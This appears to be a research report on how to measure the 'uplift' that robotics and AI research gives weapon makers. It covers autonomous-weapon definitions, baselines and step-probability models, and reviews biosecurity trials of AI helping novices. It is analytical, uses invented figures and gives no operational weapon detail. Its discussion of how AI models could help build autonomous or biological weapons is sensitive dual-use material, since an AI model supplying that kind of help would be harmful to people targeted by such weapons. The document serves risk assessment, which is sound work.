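# Measuring weapons uplift from embodied AI and robotics research

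## What weapons uplift means in robotics

Weapons uplift is how much more a given advance or tool lets someone achieve with a weapon than they could without it. In robotics, the advance may be a better way for a drone to find its route, for a robot hand to grip, or for a group of machines to work together. It provides uplift if it makes autonomous weapons meaningfully easier to build or use. Researchers mostly publish such work with deliveries, surgery or warehouses in mind, but soldiers and armed groups can read the same papers and download the same code. Measuring uplift means estimating how much they gain, as a number or at least a defensible range.

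Much of this research is now called embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, drone or vehicle. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining features of factory arms, which have bodies but little autonomy, and chatbots, which can reason but have no bodies. The paper adds that the term is partly marketing, since the field grew out of ordinary robotics.

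### Uplift and baseline

An uplift figure compares an actor's success rate without the advance, p₀, to their success rate with it, p₁. The baseline, p₀, assumes the actor can use everything else already available. Absolute uplift is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, and relative uplift is the ratio p₁ / p₀.

In a hypothetical, harmless test, people must get a drone to fly itself through a warehouse to a marked shelf. A research group then releases a new navigation program.

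| Who tries | Without the program | With the program | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| Hobbyists | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Professional engineers | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06 |

Beginners show the largest ratio, but a thousand attempts by beginners yield only four extra successes, compared with 200 for hobbyists. Beginners become five times as likely to succeed, while their success rate rises by less than half a percentage point, and either figure alone would mislead a reader. The ratio is also undefined when nobody succeeds at baseline, because p₀ is then zero. An estimate therefore needs both the ratio and the difference for each actor class, meaning a group of possible users with similar resources, such as lone individuals, armed groups, small states or major militaries.

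The baseline changes as other tools become available. Suppose hobbyists succeed 10 percent of the time with no program, 25 percent with an older free program, and 30 percent with the new one. The new program adds 5 points, but an evaluator who compared it with having no program would measure a gain of 20 points, overstating its effect fourfold.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines the term. UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, and the US Defense Department have each written a working definition,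 and the two are nearly the same.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, after activation, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means applying force to it. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike. The definition does not require AI, and it already covers mines and some ship and vehicle defences that shoot down incoming missiles.

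The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported it, covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that a person supervises and can override. The directive that contains this definition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not apply to mines or unarmed platforms. The definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets, as well as the drone that carries out the strike.

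An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It is at the far end of a scale that starts with remote control, where a person picks the target and flies the machine until impact. With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target, but software keeps the drone on it during the last part of the flight, even if the radio link fails. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and this normally includes weapons with terminal guidance. More autonomous weapons choose and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can step in, and fully autonomous ones don't need anyone to watch.

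Real weapons are hard to place at one point on this scale. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly run a whole mission alone but serves as a semi-autonomous weapon because its operator makes the final decision to strike. Analysts and the manufacturer still disagree about whether a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, acted on its own in Libya. An observer therefore cannot tell a weapon's level of autonomy from its hardware. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning.

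The ICRC's definition does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can navigate by itself or "lock on" to a target that a person has already chosen. An advance in navigation could therefore make armed drones far more effective without creating any new autonomous weapons. An evaluator who counts only autonomous weapons will miss that gain, which may be larger than the gain from those weapons.

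### Navigation, manipulation and swarms

All three fields are dual-use. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, use that term for technology with a good primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin works on arms control at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

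Navigation research develops ways for a machine to work out where it is, where the obstacles are and how to reach a goal, often using cameras and no satellite positioning. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and survey drones all depend on it. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) note in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the US Army has sought fully automated supply convoys, and that navies want submarines that steer themselves because seawater blocks radio signals. Jamming can also block the signals between a drone and its pilot. A machine that navigates by itself is less affected when it loses contact with its operator, which is why Righetti and Boulanin think it easy to foresee camera-based navigation software being used in surveillance and strike drones.

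Manipulation research is about getting robots to grip, move and use objects whose shape and position they do not know beforehand. Much recent work uses vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They generate a movement piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates a sentence. The civilian aims include surgery, care work and unpacking groceries. Armies want robots that can clear bombs, move supplies and repair equipment. The link to weapons is weaker here, since a flying munition does not need to handle objects. Better manipulation would probably matter more for making and servicing weapons than for using them. Righetti and Boulanin rate an open-source surgical robot as less risky than drone flight-control software.

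A swarm is a set of robots that coordinate among themselves without a separate operator steering each one. Researchers want the robots to divide up a job, avoid collisions and carry on when some of them fail or lose contact. Farmers could survey fields this way, and rescuers could search a disaster area. Swarms appeal to militaries because, if every drone needs a trained pilot, the number of pilots limits the number of drones in the air. Just Security reports that Anduril, which makes the Altius, already advertises teams of cheap autonomous machines under one human operator.

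### Two sources of uplift

A weapon maker can get help with robotics from two sources, which call for different tests. One is a robotics advance that they use directly, whether a paper, code, a dataset or a trained model. The other is a general AI model, such as a commercial chatbot or coding agent, that can explain a method, write software or find out why a machine will not fly straight.

To measure uplift from a new release, an evaluator compares people who have the release with people who have everything except it. To measure uplift from an AI model, the evaluator compares people who have the model with people who have only the usual books, websites and older tools. The remedies also differ, because a company can change or restrict a model that it hosts, but nobody can recall code that thousands of people have copied. Open AI models are like released code in this respect, because people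 can copy their weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and the Chinese military use Meta's open Llama models.

The two sources also interact. In the warehouse test, the new program took hobbyists from 10 to 30 percent. Suppose a coding assistant alone takes them to 15 percent, but the program and assistant together take them to 60, because the assistant gets the program working for people who could not install it themselves. The program then adds 20 percentage points for hobbyists without the assistant and 45 for those with it. Both figures are correct, but an estimate that does not state which AI tools were in the baseline is hard to interpret and will become outdated quickly as assistants improve.

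Uplift is also distinct from the danger that someone will hijack existing robots. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND study (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), examines hijacked household robots, cars and drones, and expressly excludes states that build their own AI-driven machines for war. Hijacking depends mainly on weak security in other people's robots, so measuring how much research adds to a weapon maker's skill would be of little use in assessing that danger.

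### Why robotics is a different problem from biology

The best-known uplift studies concern biological weapons, but their methods can't be carried straight over to robotics because the starting point is very different. Few actors can make a biological or nuclear weapon, whereas Righetti and Boulanin write that home-made mobile weapons are "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". Governments regulate nuclear and biological research heavily, and the main preprint servers for biology and medicine screen submissions for material that poses a security risk. Robotics has no specific rules of this kind and little guidance.

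Shops openly sell drone parts, including the computing hardware. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an advanced military drone, able to fly in swarms, whose onboard computer was a commercial module rated at 100 trillion operations per second, far below the US export-control threshold at the time of 4,800 trillion. They also thought that engineering talent was neither scarce nor restricted, and that the quality and scope of military training data would limit the spread of effective autonomous weapons. If they are right, data is the bottleneck, the necessary step that most limits success, and a better navigation algorithm would change little for an actor who lacks the data. The claim is plausible for militaries that want reliable target recognition, but it seems weaker for a group that would be content with a drone that flies to a fixed point.

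Militaries also already use the technology. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from public data up to 2024 and marks 14 of them as deployed. Several of those are planning or command software, and the list does not establish that any given system chose its own targets in combat. Still, military use is clearly growing. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). For an army with its own programmes and suppliers, one more published paper probably adds little. But real use leaves evidence that evaluators can study, and such evidence is rarely available for biological weapons.

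The third difference, which changes the measurement most, is that simple remotely piloted weapons already work. Righetti and Boulanin report that armed groups such as the Islamic State have been turning commercial drones into weapons for almost a decade. In biology, an evaluator can test whether a novice can complete a difficult procedure at all. In robotics, the evaluator has to compare an autonomous weapon with a cheap one that a person can already fly. The autonomous version has to improve on the piloted one, for example by working under jamming, needing less training, or letting one person control more machines. If a piloted drone already does what the user needs, autonomy may provide no uplift.

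### The argument over openness

Righetti and Boulanin argue that open research and software already lower the barriers for states and armed groups. Their examples include free flight-control software that Ukrainian drone makers now use widely in attack drones. But they say that closing off research and software indiscriminately would be "very damaging", and they prefer graded measures aimed at the riskiest material.

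Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry more about how governments will restrict AI research than about the release of the research itself. In 2024 they predicted that the military value of AI would lead to visa bans, censored publications and export limits. They argued that these measures would not stop autonomous weapons from spreading, because the expertise and code are already everywhere. They cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who went on to lead China's rocket programme. They would regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets, but not general hardware and models. The 2025 paper adds that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI, and that policymakers who cannot tell how much a civilian advance matters may over-regulate to guard against the worst case. This is a good reason to measure uplift,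 whether it turns out to be large or small.

Perlo and colleagues consider a wider range of risks, including physical harm, whether malicious or accidental, and informational, economic and social risks such as surveillance and lost jobs. They write mainly about civilian robots, and the immediate malicious risk they see is the misuse of machines already on sale. On that view, weapons uplift must be weighed against other concerns, and a rule that reduced it while delaying safer cars or aids for disabled people could do net harm.

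The disagreement over openness may be partly about two different quantities, the uplift from all free robotics software and the uplift from a single new release. The software as a whole can give an armed group a great deal of help, as Righetti and Boulanin's examples suggest, even if any one release adds almost nothing because the rest is already available. Withholding one paper would then achieve little, but a field that never withheld anything would keep raising what everyone can do. Both sides rely on cases and reasoning rather than success rates with and without a particular release.

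## Defining the question: who is helped, by what, to do what

To measure weapons uplift, an evaluator first has to specify the actor class, the advance, the outcome and the baseline. Without them, "Does this research help build weapons?" has no measurable answer, because almost any result in robotics could help someone a little. A complete question might ask how much releasing a particular navigation program raises the chance that an armed group with a few amateur programmers can field a working autonomous weapon within a year, compared with the group's chance using everything else that is freely available. The answer may be quite different if the actor is a major military or the baseline leaves out older free programs.

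*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of "uplift" among leading organisations, so the word alone does not specify who is helped, by what, or to do what. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute means the help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one version of a model to the next. A finding of "little uplift" could therefore answer a different question at each organisation.

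### Marginal risk

Much of this reasoning comes from a debate about whether AI developers should publish their models' weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk such releases add relative to closed models or to older technology such as web search. They call this added risk marginal risk. Engineers in other industries already used similar comparisons. For example, a European transport rule requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

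The framework asks an analyst to do six things:

1. Name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against this list and judged six incomplete. They found those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

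They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes, because attackers have had automated tools for years and defenders can use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make such images easily and no good defence was foreseeable.

In robotics, too, the question should specify defences. The simplest way is to include them in the outcome, since a drone that completes its flight without interference may fail when someone jams its signals. An uplift estimate does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of, two limits that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework.

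### Actors, advances and outcomes

A class such as "non-experts" is too loose to test. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defined it more narrowly in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study of whether language models help people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The study also specified the outcome, a plan for an attack with at least 100 casualties, and gave the comparison group an ordinary search engine. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, so an evaluation based only on the quality of the instructions would have raised concern about more types of weapon.

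A robotics evaluator could similarly limit the question to, for example, people who have built a hobby drone but never written flight software. The evaluator would also need to limit their money and time, because a determined amateur with two free years may do better than a professional with a weekend.

Real actors fall into these classes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven kinds of misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, three of the six weapons cases were in China, two were in Russia and one was in Yemen. Different classes probably gain in different ways. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI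 models* (2026) suggests that small groups would gain expertise they never had, while states would get more work out of a limited number of engineers. It adds that a shortage of materials would still hold many of them back. Anthropic did not measure uplift directly, so this is only a reasonable expectation.

The advance has to be something an evaluator can give to one group and keep from another. A named paper, a paper with its code, or a trained model would qualify, but "progress in navigation" is too broad. For an AI assistant, the evaluator should record the version and its tools, because a later version may give a different result.

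The evaluator has to define the outcome, because "builds an autonomous weapon" could mean one successful flight in a field or a machine that works every week in bad weather. The evaluator also has to say whether the success rate is per flight, per project or per year. Time and cost are worth measuring too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of cyberattacks that measured how much AI reduced the cost of the most expensive steps. A test that recorded only success could miss an advance that cut a year's work to a month, because the final success rate might not change.

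The actor's starting point matters too. Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, which is help making a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, which is help improving an existing plan. An armed group that already flies piloted drones is looking for revisionist uplift, while a lone individual may have no plan yet and need generative uplift.

### Three baselines

The baseline is probably the easiest of the four parts to get wrong without noticing. In an invented example, 48 percent of hobbyists with a new AI assistant succeed in programming a drone to inspect a bridge without a pilot.

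| Baseline | Success at baseline | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 38 points | 4.8 |
| Last year's AI | 30% | 18 points | 1.6 |
| Everything now freely available | 45% | 3 points | 1.07 |

All three rows are correct. A company that wants to know whether withholding this assistant would achieve anything should look at the bottom row, because people who can't get it will use the next best tool. A government that wants to know how far AI as a whole has changed what hobbyists can do needs the top row. The middle row is useful for checking whether last year's assessment still holds.

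A comparison with people working without AI is becoming artificial because, as Anthropic's *Project Pilot* points out, people no longer write software that way. "Last year's AI" refers to different systems each year, so two reports that use it as a baseline may not be comparable.

If the baseline is everything now available, the total uplift can grow unnoticed. Ten successive releases that each show a relative uplift of only 1.1 would together raise a 10 percent success rate to 26 percent. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this the "boiling frog" effect. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published AI safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Intolerable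 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise accepts comparisons with other models but warns against relying on them alone.

Williams and colleagues add that companies often can't tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. This is less of a problem for open robotics code, which an evaluator can download and run, but it is still a problem for closed military systems.

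*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which kind of baseline they used. They should do at least this, but it would be better to report two figures, one measured against everything available today and one against what was available on a fixed date. The first informs the decision about a single release, and the second tracks the total increase since that date.

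A baseline of zero also needs care. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses relative uplift as its main measure and flags a zero baseline, where the ratio is undefined, for the closest scrutiny. This rule makes sense when the task really was impossible before, but in a small trial a zero may be luck. If none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

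### How usable the advance is

Two releases of the same idea can give very different amounts of help. Righetti and Boulanin list several factors that affect how likely someone is to misuse open robotics work. One is the field, since work on swarms offers a malicious user more than work on surgical robots does. Another is maturity, because a theoretical paper takes much more effort to misuse than a finished software package.

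Who can get the work, and how easily, depends on the form of release, such as an open code repository, a compiled library that exposes only a few functions, or an article behind a paywall. The expertise needed to reuse the work matters just as much. Righetti and Boulanin note that even technically skilled people can fail to reuse untested and undocumented code. They also expect trained models that work on many kinds of robot to become increasingly "misuse-ready", because such models require less engineering from the user.

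To judge the harm, they ask who or what would suffer, whether the harm would happen once in one place or repeatedly and on a large scale, and whether the misuse would cause it directly. They then suggest scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiplying the scores.

These scores are a sensible way to decide which projects deserve a closer look, but they do not measure uplift because they include no baseline. A mature, well-documented swarm package could get the same score whether it was the first of its kind or the tenth. The factors are more useful as inputs to an uplift estimate. The field of work suggests which part of the weapon maker's task gets easier, and the other factors suggest by how much and for whom.

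### Multiplying the steps

An autonomous weapon has to do several things, and failure at any one of them can sink the whole project. In general terms, the actor needs:

- a platform, meaning a machine that moves
- control, so that the machine does what its software commands
- navigation, to reach the right area
- recognition, to tell the intended target from everything else
- field reliability, so that all of this still works outside the test site.

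Andon Labs split an indoor drone task into five parts in a similar way for Drone-Bench, the test that *Project Pilot* describes.

Field reliability should be a separate item on the list because a system that succeeds in testing may not do so in the field. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that AI can fail in surroundings that differ from its training, even when a person would think the differences irrelevant. They add that a system trained on many landscapes can lose some of that breadth if its developers keep tuning it for a single test site.

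Suppose that an armed group has the following chances of managing each function. The figures are invented.

| Function | Before the advance | After the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Control | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Navigation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Recognition | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Field reliability | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.65% | 2.6% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of managing all five is the product of their probabilities: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.00648, or about 0.65 percent. A navigation advance that raises the 0.2 to 0.8 increases the product to about 2.6 percent, a fourfold relative uplift and an absolute uplift of about two percentage points.

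The relative uplift is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which depends only on the step that changed. The absolute uplift is the change in that step's probability multiplied by the probabilities of the other four steps, or 0.6 × 0.0324 = 1.9 percentage points. Those four steps limit the gain, so even perfect navigation would raise this group's chance of success to only 3.2 percent. After the advance, the bottleneck is no longer navigation but control and field reliability.

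A stronger actor can gain more from a smaller improvement. Suppose a major military's chances of succeeding at the five steps are 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advance lifts its navigation only from 0.9 to 0.95. Its overall chance of success rises from about 55 to 58 percent. This three-point gain is larger than the armed group's from a fourfold improvement, because the military is much more likely to succeed at the other steps.

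Uplift also depends on the form of release. If the group had only a paper describing the method, its navigation chance might rise from 0.2 to 0.25, and its overall chance to 0.8 percent. A tested and documented package might raise the navigation chance to the full 0.8. A test of the package would then greatly overstate the uplift from the paper alone.

### Substitute routes

The group could also fly piloted drones, which the example has so far left out. If these succeed 27 percent of the time, they are the group's best option both before and after the advance, so the fourfold gain in the autonomous route gives the group no uplift.

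Suppose the defenders jam the radio link, as both sides have done in Ukraine, and piloted success falls to 2.7 percent while the autonomous route is unaffected. Even with jamming, piloting was about four times as likely to succeed as autonomy before the advance. After the advance, the two are nearly equal, at 2.7 and 2.6 percent. An evaluator who measured only success without jamming would miss this change.

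By the strict measure, uplift is still zero, because piloting remains slightly better. That result seems too simple. If a later advance raised field reliability from 0.3 to 0.4, the autonomous route would reach 3.5 percent and overtake piloting. The later advance would get credit for the whole gain of 0.8 points, even though the autonomous route would have reached only 0.9 percent without the better navigation. When several advances matter only in combination, an evaluator should estimate their uplift together as well as separately.

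An actor may also be able to try both routes. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works under jamming rises from 3.3 to 5.2 percent. The navigation advance then adds about two percentage points again, even though it never became the best single option.

The same test applies to the advance itself, since another navigation program may work just as well. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats a model as posing heightened marginal risk only if it is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

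### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The steps are rarely independent. Suppose a quarter of armed groups have a good engineer and succeed 90 percent of the time at both control and field reliability, while the rest succeed 10 percent of the time at each. The average success rate for each step is 30 percent, as in the example. Multiplying the averages gives a 9 percent chance of succeeding at both, but the true figure is 21 percent, because the same groups tend to succeed at both. If better navigation helps all the groups equally, the overall chance rises from 1.5 percent before the advance to 6 percent after it. The relative uplift is still a factor of four, but the absolute uplift is 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.9.

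Errors can also pass from one step to the next. In the Drone-Bench work, a model's faulty map of the office spoiled its later attempts to find its position and move between rooms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the paper by Murray and colleagues, handles this by asking experts for the probability of each step given the one before. If every probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying them gives the exact probability of completing the whole sequence. But these probabilities are harder for experts to estimate, and a single advance may change several of them.

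The number of steps also affects the answer. An evaluator who gives each of five steps a 0.7 chance of success gets an overall chance of 17 percent. With ten steps, the result is under 3 percent. Murray and colleagues find that smaller steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where help matters, but that they can leave out routes an attacker might take. Experts may also picture different methods for different steps, so that the product describes no coherent plan. The paper advises against splitting a step when data on its overall result already exist. For example, a known field failure rate for a whole class of drones is better than the product of ten estimates.

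Actors also make repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Before the advance | After the advance | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65% | 2.6% | 1.9 points | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 23% | 17 points | 3.7 |
| 100 | 48% | 93% | 45 points | 1.9 |

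The modest two-point gain would become very large for an actor who can make a hundred independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a group that cannot get control to work will fail every time, and one that has solved it doesn't have to solve it again. It may be better to estimate separately whether the group can ever build a working machine and how often that machine succeeds in use.

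An actor may care more about total successes than about the chance of success per attempt. Murray and colleagues model risk as the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the harm per success. They distinguish help that makes an attack better from help that lets an attacker make more of them. If one pilot can make ten attempts a day at 27 percent, the pilot averages 2.7 successes. If one person can launch 200 autonomous machines at 2.6 percent, they average 5.2, compared with 1.3 before the advance. By total successes, the advance makes the autonomous machines the better option, even without jamming. An actor with only ten machines would still do better with a pilot.

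Anonymity could matter in a similar way, because someone who fears arrest might accept a lower chance of success in exchange for being far away when the machine is used. Gupta and colleagues asked their reviewers for separate ratings of a plan's technical quality and the chance that security forces would stop the plot, and a robotics study could do the same. Lower personal risk might also tempt people who would otherwise not try. A success rate per attempt doesn't measure that effect, so the number of attempts needs a separate estimate.

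## Learning from biosecurity trials

Most experiments on weapons uplift come from biology. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. In the early experiments, participants only produced a written plan. In later ones they did laboratory work, and AI helped much less than it had with the written plans.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack. Compared with teams that had only the internet, teams with one AI model scored slightly lower and teams with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same year, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy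 by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't significant either, but they are a hint that experts may benefit more from a model than novices do. Anthropic later ran similar trials of its Claude models, in which people had up to two days to draft a plan.

Planning studies have doubtful construct validity, meaning they may not measure the ability they are meant to. A plan that scores well has convinced the expert who graded it, but the person who wrote it might be unable to carry it out.

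### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could do hands-on biology work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

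For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory four hours a day, five days a week. Each worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used does not cause disease, so this was a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for a harmful one because it requires some of the same abilities.

The researchers supplied the equipment and materials but no instructions. Participants received a goal, such as keeping a batch of cells alive through several rounds of growth, and had to find a method themselves. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

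The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. The internet group could search, read forums and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome in advance, so they could not pick a more flattering one afterwards.

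| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |

Absolute uplift on the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points. Among the core tasks, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days earlier. The difference was statistically significant only among those who attended regularly. That result calls for some caution, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

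### What nine successes can show

The ratio of 0.79 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. AI would cut the success rate by about three quarters at the bottom of this range and more than double it at the top.

The interval is wide because only nine people finished. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38. If six more had finished, it would have been 1.97, and a reader might have concluded that AI doubles a novice's chances.

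If AI doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, the AI group in a trial of this size would still have no more finishers than the internet group about one time in seven. If AI had no effect, a result of four against five would be quite ordinary. The main outcome is therefore compatible with both possibilities and doesn't support a headline such as "AI gives novices no help".

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

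Others misjudged this too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecasts were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 percent. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Their ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them, but evaluators should measure a baseline with a pilot test when they can, rather than rely on experts' guesses.

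Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated a relative uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 86 percent. They chose this analysis after they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

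A ratio of 1.4 would add less than three percentage points to a success rate of 6.6 percent, but 20 points to a rate of 50 percent.

The better evidence that AI helped comes from the steps within tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones in that task. Using a second model that accounted for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

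Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Videos can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool, which is hard to explain in text.

### Why people with AI failed

One popular explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked with RAND researchers to check this against the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks.

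In one task, participants first had to choose the right components and method on a computer, then assemble the components by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having made the right choice. But many had requested several components at once, including the right ones, and later used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right components, and only 29 of those also used the right method.

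| How one counts those who chose correctly | Reached the hands-on step | Succeeded | Success rate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what they requested | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| By what they used | 29 | 12 | 41% |

On the first count, poor manual skill looks like the main problem. On the second, about half of the people who had requested materials failed before manual skill could matter, often because the models had given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

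The 41 percent is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills, and some of those who chose wrongly would probably have failed anyway. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they help explain its failures but don't show how much better than the internet group it would have done with correct advice. Still, they weaken the case for treating the result as proof of a lasting barrier, because better models can avoid giving bad advice, even though they can't improve users' manual skills.

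### Large gains on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. The novices worked entirely on computers ("in silico"), answering difficult biology questions and completing long design and coding tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. They used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

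The odds of success were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for novices with only the internet, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare successes with failures, so a success rate of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, a relative uplift of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points.

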